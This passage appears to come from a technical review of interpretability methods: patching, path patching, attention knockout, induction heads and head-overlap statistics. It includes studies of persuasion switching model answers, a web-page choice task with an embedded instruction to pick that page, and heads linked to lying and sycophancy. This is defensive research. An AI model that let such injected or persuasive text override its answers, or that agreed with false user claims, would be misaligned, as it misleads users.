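| None | 65.6% |
| Equally many random heads | 37.5% |
| Selected with random numbers | 12.5% |
| Selected with activations from the same problem | 0% |

These are the results for sets selected by divergence. In the third row, a search that patches in meaningless numbers also finds heads the model badly needs. Such a search favours heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Accuracy on direct answers was 6.3% after zeroing these heads, compared with 12.5% after zeroing those selected with real activations. Damage from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head carries anything specific to reasoning.

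### A direction that works although the model doesn't use it

To find out what a head carries, a researcher may go further and patch only one direction in its output. This adds a new way to go wrong, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* With $a$ for an activation vector and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the patch replaces only the part of the target activation that lies along $v$:

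$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{tgt}} + \left(v^\top a_{\text{src}} - v^\top a_{\text{tgt}}\right) v$$

Patching along $v$ can switch the answer even if the model doesn't store the relevant information along $v$. This is because $v$ may combine two directions that the model doesn't use for this purpose: a disconnected direction, which differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has the same value in both runs. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

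Their toy network illustrates this. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the input to the output. Let the source input be 5 and the target input 1, so that the hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching either the first or the second value alone has no effect. But patching along the sum of their two directions, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the target's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the source run, even though the patch leaves the third value unchanged.

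Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They studied an MLP that sits between the heads that signal where the repeated name is and the heads that copy the other name. This MLP contributes little to the task, but they used gradient descent to find a single direction in it that appeared to carry the position of the names. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

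Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, so the test may reject explanations that its inventors would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

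The toy network gives the reply some support. Makelov and colleagues note that the same network can be described with rotated axes, and that the supposedly illusory direction then becomes the one the network uses to compute its output. They answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This answer is convincing if the aim is to identify which component is responsible for the output, but less so if the aim is only to find a direction that controls the output. The two sides also overlap, since Geiger is an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

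### How far the problem extends to whole heads

Patching a whole head avoids this problem. The patch changes the residual stream by $W_O(z^{\text{src}} - z^{\text{tgt}})$. A dormant direction has the same value in both runs, so it drops out of the difference. A disconnected direction has no effect on the output. In the toy network, copying all three hidden values gives (5, 0, 5), which leaves the dormant value at zero.

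Patching a direction inside a head is also less risky than patching one inside an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. A head maps 64 numbers to 768, so its output projection needn't discard any, although later layers may not use some. A simple check is to patch the whole head as well. If that has almost no effect but patching the direction has a large one, the direction is suspect. The three directions that Sun and colleagues found in Llama-3 pass this check, because patching the whole head also had a large effect.

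A related problem can still arise when a search chooses only some of the heads. Makelov and colleagues point out that their illusion is equivalent to patching one of two signals that normally cancel. Two heads could cancel in the same way. Suppose head A contributes +1 to the logit difference in the source run and −1 in the target run, while head B contributes −1 and +1, so that together they contribute nothing in either run. If we patch only A from the source run into the target run, both heads contribute +1, and the total of +2 may be enough to switch the answer. The set {A} would then be sufficient, although the pair contributes nothing to the difference between the two modes.

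Comparing against random heads or testing on held-out questions wouldn't reveal this cancellation, because the effect of patching A is real and repeatable. Patching A and B together would reveal it, because that restores the balance. A researcher who has found a small set should therefore also patch all the heads in the same layers and check whether the behaviour still switches. In the lying study, patching all 320 heads in the five layers still produced most of the switch, so cancellation among those heads could explain at most the extra accuracy that Campbell and colleagues gained by patching only 46.

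## Tracing information into and out of the selected heads

A set of heads can pass all these tests even if we don't know what each head does or how the heads affect one another. Some may write the answer into the residual stream, while others only change what those heads attend to. Researchers usually identify these roles by tracing backwards from the logits.

### Which heads write to the answer

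The final residual stream is a sum, and the logits are a linear function of it apart from the last layer normalisation. We can therefore compute what each head adds to the logit difference without patching anything. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the rows of the final matrix for the two answers, with the normalisation's learned weights folded in, and let $\sigma$ be the number by which the normalisation divides the stream. The direct logit attribution of head $h$ is

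$$\text{DLA}(h) = \frac{(u_a - u_b)^\top W_O^h z^h}{\sigma}$$

where $z^h$ is the head's output at the last token. Apart from a constant, the attributions of all heads, all MLPs and the original token embedding add up to the logit difference. They describe the run as it happened, and because of self-repair they don't predict what happens when a head is missing.

To interpret a patch, we compare its total effect with the change in the head's direct attribution. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 2.0 but raises the head's direct attribution by only 0.2, the other 1.8 comes from the patch's effect on later layers. The 46 heads in the lying study seem to act mainly through later layers.

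A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so we can also split its attribution by token. Token $j$ contributes $A_{ij}\,(u_a - u_b)^\top W_O W_V x_j / \sigma$. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this split to measure separately what heads take from the subject of a factual prompt and what they take from the words that name the relation. However, the token a head reads from is not always where the information began. In the same paper, stopping the relation tokens from attending to the subject changed how much the relation tokens supported the right answer, so some information about the subject had already moved to them.

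In the name-completion task, Wang and colleagues found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small directly raise the right name's logit. The more these heads attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit (correlation above 0.81). To check whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the residual stream at each name through a head's $W_O W_V$ and the unembedding matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

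### Path patching

Direct attribution says nothing about how one head affects another. An ordinary patch doesn't isolate this either, because its effect spreads along every route to the output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure a single connection, from a sender head to a receiver. The receiver can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. In the terms used here, the algorithm is:

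1. Run the model on the source prompt and on the target prompt, and store every head's output in both runs.
2. Run the target prompt again with the sender's output from the source run. Hold all other heads at their stored target values, but let the MLPs and normalisations respond.
3. Record what reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the target prompt once more with no change except that the receiver gets the recorded input. Let everything after the receiver run as usual.
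5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched target run.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step removes every route that passes through a third head. The fourth step is needed because those frozen heads would also block the receiver's effect on later layers.

If we hold the MLPs and the normalisation fixed as well, the change in the receiver's query has a simple form:

$$\Delta q = \frac{1}{\sigma} W_Q^{\text{receiver}} W_O^{\text{sender}} \left(z^{\text{source}} - z^{\text{target}}\right)$$

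Here $\sigma$ comes from the normalisation before the receiver. For keys and values, $W_K$ or $W_V$ replaces $W_Q$. Two heads can be strong individually and still have no direct connection if the sender writes in directions that the receiver's matrix maps to zero.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two functions, each of which adds its output to a running total, as layers do:

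$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies of $x$ are equal. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares it. With a target input of 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching $f_0$ everywhere with its value for a source input of 2 gives 25 + 4 + 1 = 30, a total effect of 18. Changing only $x_3$ to 2 gives 25 + 2 + 1 = 28, so 16 of the 18 passes through $f_1$. Changing only $x_1$ to 2 gives 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the other 2 goes straight to the output.

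### Queries, keys and values

A sender can affect a receiver through the receiver's queries, keys or values. A changed query alters which tokens the receiver attends to from one position. A changed key alters how much the receiver attends to one token from every later position. A changed value alters what the receiver copies without changing the attention weights. In models whose heads share keys and values, the receiver needs its own copy of them so that the change doesn't affect the other heads.

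The name-completion circuit contains all three kinds of path. Wang and colleagues patched from versions of the sentences with three unrelated names and averaged over more than 200 pairs. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they found these steps:

| Receiver | Senders | Where the senders attend |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Mary |
| Queries of those three heads, at the last token | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The second "John" |
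| Values of those four heads, at the second "John" | Four earlier heads | The first "John" (two heads) or the token after it (two heads) |
| Keys of the last two heads, at the token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | The previous token |

They also found out what the four middle heads send. These heads might pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. The researchers patched the four heads' outputs from sentences in which they had changed the name, the position or both. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Let $t$ be 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the opposite name. The resulting logit difference was close to

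$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

so the position matters more than twice as much as the name. The four earlier heads seem to supply only the position. Patching them with a changed position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the middle heads, while patching them with a different name at the same position had less than 8%. This is the same logic as the different-question test for honesty and lying, and a researcher could apply it to each connection in a set of lying heads.

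A neat chain of this kind can still leave out most of what happens. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of two induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. In the standard account, the query comes straight from the current token, the value comes straight from the token to be copied, and the key comes from a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. The researchers kept only these paths into the induction heads, fed all other paths into them a random text, and measured how much the loss on each token changed. They scored the account as

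$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when only the listed paths are kept}}{\text{change when no path through the two heads is kept}}$$

The query account alone explained 48.7% of the effect, the key account about 53%, the value account 64.1%, and all three together only 28.2%. Much of the missing effect came from tokens that first pass through a first-layer head attending to its own position. Adding those paths raised the combined figure to 48.6%. One of the heads also repeats earlier words without matching what came before them, and adding paths for this behaviour and from other recent tokens raised the figure to 73.5%.

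Even with a high score, the list of paths may leave out redundant heads.

### Blocking attention between tokens

Path patching starts with known heads. When a researcher knows which words matter but not which heads, it is easier to block attention between groups of tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) calls this attention knockout. In the chosen layers, the researcher sets the attention scores from the later tokens to the earlier ones to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weights become zero. A large drop in performance means the model needed information to pass between those tokens in those layers.

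Researchers usually block several adjacent layers at once, since information blocked in one layer can cross in the next. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, used windows of six layers to stop the last token from attending to the subject or to the words for the relation. The largest drops came in layers 10 to 20, both for English and for the other languages. Huan and colleagues used the same method to find the layers in which the words that call for a lie affect later tokens.

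Blocking a token also makes the head copy more from the others, because the remaining weights must still sum to 1. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first token changes them to 0, 0.75 and 0.25. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) controls for such side effects by blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers, for example from an option's marker to the other options instead of to its own description. Geva and colleagues also point out that information may have crossed between the two positions in layers before the block. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that a connection doesn't matter, while a large one shows that the model still depended on it at that depth.

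### From a persuasive passage to a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues combined several of these methods in the most complete trace so far of how a prompt switches a model's answer. They used 489 four-option questions. Before the options, the prompt contained either a neutral sentence or one of the question's nine passages, each of which argued for a particular wrong answer using logic, credibility or emotion. Although the system prompt told the model to put factual accuracy first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 46.7% of cases.

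For patching, the researchers kept 277 Llama cases in which the model switched to the intended wrong answer and was reasonably sure of both answers. They copied one head's output at a time from the neutral run into the persuaded run. Patching head 17.24 raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 47.28 percentage points, and patching the next best head, 30.27, raised it by 12.00.

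Next they copied only the head's attention weights over the answer options and left its values as they were in the persuaded run. They repeated this for the leading heads, which they call decision heads, in three other models:

| Model | Head | Full output | Attention weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17.24 | +47.28 points | +42.10 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29.11 | +65.72 points | +56.87 points |
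| OLMo-2 7B | 18.19 | +36.42 points | +27.05 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.31 | +36.10 points | +28.16 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29 | +28.36 points | +19.93 points |

In Llama, the attention weights account for 89% of the effect of the full patch, so persuasion mainly changes where this head attends. In Qwen and OLMo the share is 70% to 78%, so changes in the values may contribute more. The difference between the columns doesn't measure that contribution exactly, because effects on probability don't add up.

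The head's inputs and outputs fit this explanation. It attends mostly to the line break after an option, not to the option's letter. The vectors at those positions already encode which option it is, in directions the head can read, and the head copies this information almost unchanged. Across questions, its outputs form four clusters, one per option. When persuasion succeeds, the output jumps from the right option's cluster to the wrong one's instead of moving gradually between them.

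### The routing feature

The head's weights are the same in both runs, so something in its input must redirect its attention. The attention score of token $j$ is $r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j$, where $r_q$ and $r_j$ are the residual streams at the last token and at token $j$, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's QK circuit. Sun and colleagues looked for one direction on each side, $u_q$ and $u_k$, that together reproduce these scores as well as possible:

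$$r_q^\top W_{QK}\, r_j \approx (u_q^\top r_q)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\, u_k)\,(u_k^\top r_j)$$

The first two factors are the same for every option, and their product is positive, so the option with the largest $u_k^\top r_j$ gets the most attention. The researchers call this number the option-routing feature. They fitted it to attention scores over the whole prompt, not to the answers, so checking whether it can control the answers is an independent test.

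For that test, they removed the feature from the keys of the decision heads, then added it back for one option only, at eight times its standard deviation. If the feature had no influence, the model would pick that option 25% of the time, since each option took a turn as the target. Llama picked it 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88% and Qwen, with both heads changed, 90%. Random directions and changes to the values left the rate at about 25%. The feature influences the choice, but adding it at this strength still failed in 44% of the Llama trials, so other heads, or other parts of this head's attention, evidently matter too.

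### Back to the words of the passage

To find what sets the feature, Sun and colleagues made a third version of each prompt in which the passage no longer named the wrong answer. For example, they changed "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" to "A person was a skilled navigator". They left the options unchanged and kept only versions that the model answered correctly. Copying activations between the persuasive and anonymised runs isolates the effect of the name.

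They copied the output of one attention layer at a time at the option tokens. Only a few middle layers had much effect on the answer, and these also moved the routing feature. Most of them were several layers before the decision head, and the layers immediately before it had much less effect.

Two experiments link these early layers to the decision heads. The freezing test checked whether the early layers need the decision heads' attention to change the answer. The researchers patched an early layer but held the decision heads' attention weights at their unpatched values, and most of the change disappeared. The replay test checked whether that attention is enough on its own. They recorded the attention weights that the early patch produced in these heads and copied only those into an otherwise unpatched run, which reproduced much of the change. Adding a few weaker heads near the decision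 heads usually made both results stronger, so the decision heads aren't the only route.

A freezing test should include other senders for comparison, because a late head may pass on almost anything that affects the answer, as the writer heads in the hint study did. Here the sweep across layers provides part of that comparison, and freezing only the weaker heads generally removed less of the effect.

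Finally, the researchers chose eight earlier heads in each model that attend to the passage from the options and affect the answer. They patched all eight at the option tokens, in both directions. The table shows how much of the gap in the right answer's probability each patch closed:

| Model | Persuasive activations into the anonymised run | Anonymised activations into the persuasive run |
|---|---|---|
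| Llama-3 8B | 72% | 46% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 12% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 66% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32% | 26% |

In Gemma, removing the signal from these heads undoes much of the persuasion, but supplying it hardly persuades the model. Producing the wrong answer probably requires signals from other heads as well. In Qwen, most of the effect takes some other route, whether the signal is removed or supplied. The joint patch also lacks a comparison with eight random heads from the same layers.

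The attention weights only partly support Sun and colleagues' description of these heads as reading persuasive keywords. From the text of the wrong option, the heads put 39.7% of their attention on the passage. Of that share, 28.6% went to the name of the wrong answer, which makes up 5.5% of the passage, and 52.7% went to other words. Persuasion can also work without the name. When the researchers replaced names with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, Llama still gave a wrong answer in 33.6% of cases, and head 17.24 still had the largest effect. They traced the earlier heads only for passages that name the wrong answer, so the first stage may differ when the name is missing.

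### A head for choosing options

Head 17.24 is not specific to persuasion. Sun and colleagues also tested it on questions that the model could answer only after the prompt supplied more evidence, so changing its answer was correct. The head again had the largest effect of all 1,024, and copying its output from the run with the evidence produced the right answer in 44.6% of 500 cases. It seems to select options in general, and persuasive text works by influencing it, so ablating it would be a poor defence.

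A more selective defence is to correct how the model reads the options. The researchers trained a small addition to the decision heads' keys, limited to two directions per head, to favour right answers over those argued for in the passages. On new questions, Llama's accuracy under persuasion rose from 53.7% to 75.1%, and 95% of its answers to neutral prompts stayed the same. The same training on random heads in the same layer raised accuracy only to 54.2%.

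In a second task, the model chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to choose it. Patching head 17.24's attention weights raised the probability of the original choice by 31.91 points, nearly as much as patching its full output (32.19). All these experiments, including this one, use lettered options. The heads in the hint study lost most of their influence when the model answered in its own words, and the same may happen here.

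### Tracing attention with features

The routing feature is a direction without a name. Other recent tools explain attention in terms of features that people can interpret. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to rewrite a residual stream as a sum of a few features out of a large collection. If feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ and direction $d_a$ at the query position, and feature $b$ has strength $g_b$ and direction $d_b$ at the key position, the attention score becomes

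$$\sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features attract attention. The researchers, at Anthropic, asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The heads that carried "B" to the answer attended to option B's tokens because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option redirected the model's choice. This resembles the routing feature in the four open models, where a signal at the option's own tokens also determines where the heads attend.

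The method explains a token's attention score, but the token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all other tokens. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, and 5% if the other token scores 6. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other tokens matter.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at the same kind of answer-selecting head on ordinary text. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to attend to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, which fits the broad role of head 17.24.

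They also found a case in which the attention pattern alone doesn't show why a head attends to a token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia to that word from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

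Similar tools exist for open models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts, such as one for the category of a word. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* draws graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include both attention and MLPs.

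### MLPs and the number of paths

In the original form of path patching, MLPs respond to changes in the sender head, so a path that runs through an MLP counts as direct. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) follows the same convention. A large effect between two heads may therefore depend on an MLP that transforms the signal on the way. Repeating the patch with the MLPs held at their target values shows how much of the effect remains without their response. In the persuasion trace, several layers of MLPs also lie between the heads that read the passage and the decision head, and the trace doesn't show what these MLPs contribute.

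The number of paths is a harder limit. At each layer a signal can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(H+1)^L$ chains of heads from input to output, even ignoring MLPs and token positions. For GPT-2 small this is $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the residual stream with features at every layer, so that each step of the trace crosses only one layer of heads. However, errors in these descriptions can hide part of the route. In the World War II example, they prevented the researchers from learning how the model computes the "correct answer" feature.

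Direct connections within a small set of heads are easy to test. Eight heads form at most 28 pairs, and testing queries, keys and values separately makes 84 paths. Each path takes two new runs per question, so 50 questions need 8,400 runs. But these tests cover only connections between heads already in the set. Finding every head that directly affects head 17.24 in Llama-3 would require testing all 544 heads in the 17 layers before it, which takes 163,200 runs.

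## Comparing the selected heads with induction heads and other known circuits

The heads that a search finds for lying or yielding may already have a known function. In the persuasion trace, for example, the head that seemed to respond to persuasion turned out to choose options in general. It therefore makes sense to compare a new set with well-understood heads. Induction heads are the obvious place to start because they are common and a simple test detects them in any model.

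### How an induction head works

An induction head makes a model continue a sequence in the same way as before. Take the text "Lena Voss sang first. Then Lena", and suppose that each word is one token. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Voss":

1. At "Voss", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "Lena" and adds a record of that word to the residual stream.
2. At the second "Lena", the induction head in a later layer makes a query from the current word.
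3. The query matches the key at "Voss", because the induction head computes this key from the record of "Lena" and largely ignores "Voss" itself.
4. The induction head attends to "Voss" and raises its logit.

We can write the match as a formula. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$. If we ignore everything else in the residual stream, position $i$ gives position $j$ the attention score

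$$e_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \; W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \, e_{j-1}$$

where "prev" marks the matrices of the previous-token head. In an induction head, this score is large when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of another route in GPT-2. In this route, an earlier head attends from the second "Lena" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query, and so attends to "Voss".

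### Scoring a head for induction

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In copying, it raises the logit of that token. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't help the model predict them.

To measure prefix matching, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, generate 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ and repeat them as $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$. The score is the average attention weight from each repeated token to the successor of its first occurrence:

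$$\frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $r_{51}$ is the first token of the repeat. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014. For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues compute a head's direct effect on the logits for a sequence of 25 random tokens. They compare how much the head raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the logits of all the tokens in the sequence, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1.

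A head can score high on prefix matching without copying. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model in a way that discouraged copying. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two of the top ten in a normally trained model.

A low induction score doesn't rule out a looser kind of induction, because the usual score is based only on matches between identical tokens. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which ended an earlier line and has the same vowel sound. The head matched sounds instead of tokens, then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads matched opposites or words across languages.

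Induction is a plausible mechanism when the prompt contains wrong examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models classification examples with false labels. The middle layers favoured the right answer, and then heads in late layers copied the false labels. Ablating these "false induction heads" reduced the harm from the false examples.

One of the four cues in the hint study shows the same question with a wrong label, which a literal induction head could copy. Yet heads selected using only the other three cues reversed most of the flips this cue caused. If induction heads contribute here, much of their signal probably passes through heads that also carry the other cues' effects.

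### Induction inside the name-completion circuit

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses induction heads to help avoid repeating a name. In the sentence about Mary and John, two induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Their output signals where "John" first occurred, so that later heads avoid that name, whereas plain induction would predict "went" again. So even when a selected head has a high induction score, we still need to find out how later heads use its output.

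Wang and colleagues also introduced three tests for whether a list of heads explains a behaviour. Let $F(S)$ be the average logit difference when the heads in $S$ work normally and every other head outputs an average activation. Let $M$ be the set of all heads and $C$ the proposed circuit.

- Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The name-completion circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
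- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to damage, so $|F(C \setminus T) - F(M \setminus T)|$ must be small for every subset $T$ of $C$.
- Minimality requires every head $v$ in $C$ to matter in some situation, so there must be a subset $T$ for which $|F(C \setminus T) - F(C \setminus (T \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

Backup heads make the completeness test necessary. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that copy the right name, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit that omits these backups can look faithful until someone removes the main heads.

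The invented model from earlier shows the difference, if we leave out the harmful head D and treat patched heads as working heads. A and B can replace each other, C adds 0.3, and all three together recover 0.8. The set {A, C} also recovers 0.8, so it is faithful. But removing A leaves this circuit with 0.3 and the full model with 0.8, so {A, C} is incomplete. The set {A, B, C} is complete. It also passes this minimality test, because A matters once B is gone, but it isn't minimal in the sense that every head is needed, since either A or B can be removed without loss.

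A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The circuit closely matched the model on random subsets, but a greedy search found others on which the two differed widely, so the explanation is incomplete.

Two studies of the same mechanism may select different heads, such as {A, C} in one and {B, C} in the other. Researchers can avoid mistaking these for different mechanisms by comparing complete sets, or by checking whether the heads missing from one list can replace heads on the other.

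### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads and function-vector heads have been proposed as competing explanations for how models learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they shared 5% to 15% of their heads. Still, the function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

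This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablation but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

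The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank in larger models.

Induction heads can be essential for predicting sequences from their own patterns but mostly unnecessary for tasks such as naming antonyms. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely damaged the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

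Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads during the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. One explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the changing heads may combine induction with another function. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too.

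Sahin and colleagues tested this link by training a 1-billion-parameter model while leaving out the loss on tokens it could predict by repeating an earlier sequence, which were 31.7% of all tokens. Its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. But it learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same time as the normal model. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered for those tasks.

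Models therefore don't seem to need strong induction heads to learn such tasks. Weak ones may still help, because the altered training didn't remove prefix matching completely. One of the model's 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the normal model.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose two searches in a model with $N$ heads each select $K$ heads. If the selections were random and independent, the expected number of heads in common would be

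$$\frac{K^2}{N}$$

Two sets of 72 heads chosen at random from 5,120 would share $72^2 / 5120 = 1.01$ heads on average. Under the hypergeometric distribution, they would share five or more about 0.4% of the time. An overlap of 57 is far more than chance would plausibly produce.

Dividing the overlap by the overlap expected by chance favours large models. Sharing 57 of 72 heads in a model with 5,120 is 56 times chance, while sharing 13 of 15 in a model with 208 is only 12 times chance, even though the smaller model shares more of its list (87% against 79%). The percentage shared is a fairer way to compare models.

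Random heads from the whole model are also too easy a comparison. Both searches may favour the middle layers simply because much of the model's processing of the question happens there. If layer $\ell$ has $n_\ell$ heads, and the two lists contain $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ of them, the layer-matched expectation is

$$\sum_\ell \frac{a_\ell \, b_\ell}{n_\ell}$$

If both lists of 72 heads were spread evenly over the same five 64-head layers, they would share 16 heads by chance instead of one. In practice, researchers shuffle the head labels within each layer thousands of times and count how often the shuffled lists overlap as much as the real ones.

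A cut-off at $K$ heads ignores the order of the list and treats a head that just missed it like one with no effect. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking, but most heads have scores near zero, so much of their order is noise. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses rank-biased overlap instead, which gives more weight to the top. With $X_d$ for the number of heads that appear in the first $d$ places of both lists, it is roughly

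$$(1-p) \sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} \, \frac{X_d}{d}$$

With $p = 0.9$, the first ten places carry about 86% of the weight.

All these measures compare the lists with chance, but we also need to know how much the list for one behaviour changes when we use a different sample of questions. If two samples for the same behaviour give lists that share only 60% of their heads, an overlap of 55% between two behaviours is close to the most we could expect.

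### Sycophancy and false statements

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey compares the heads that respond when a user states a false belief with those that respond when the model judges a false statement. The prompts for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistake, state what the user believes and end with "Am I correct?" The prompts for the other task ask whether a statement about a different fact is true or false. The paper calls this task "factual lying", which is misleading because the prompts don't ask the model to lie. Both kinds of prompt have a version with a true claim and a version with a false one.

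Pandey ranks heads by how much their average output at the last token differs between the two versions:

$$w_h = \left\| W_O^h \left( \bar{z}_h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar{z}_h^{\text{right}} \right) \right\|$$

This needs no patching, so it is cheap even for a large model. These are some of the results, with $K$ set to about the square root of the number of heads:

| Model | Heads | Top heads compared | In both lists | Share |
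|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% |
| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% |

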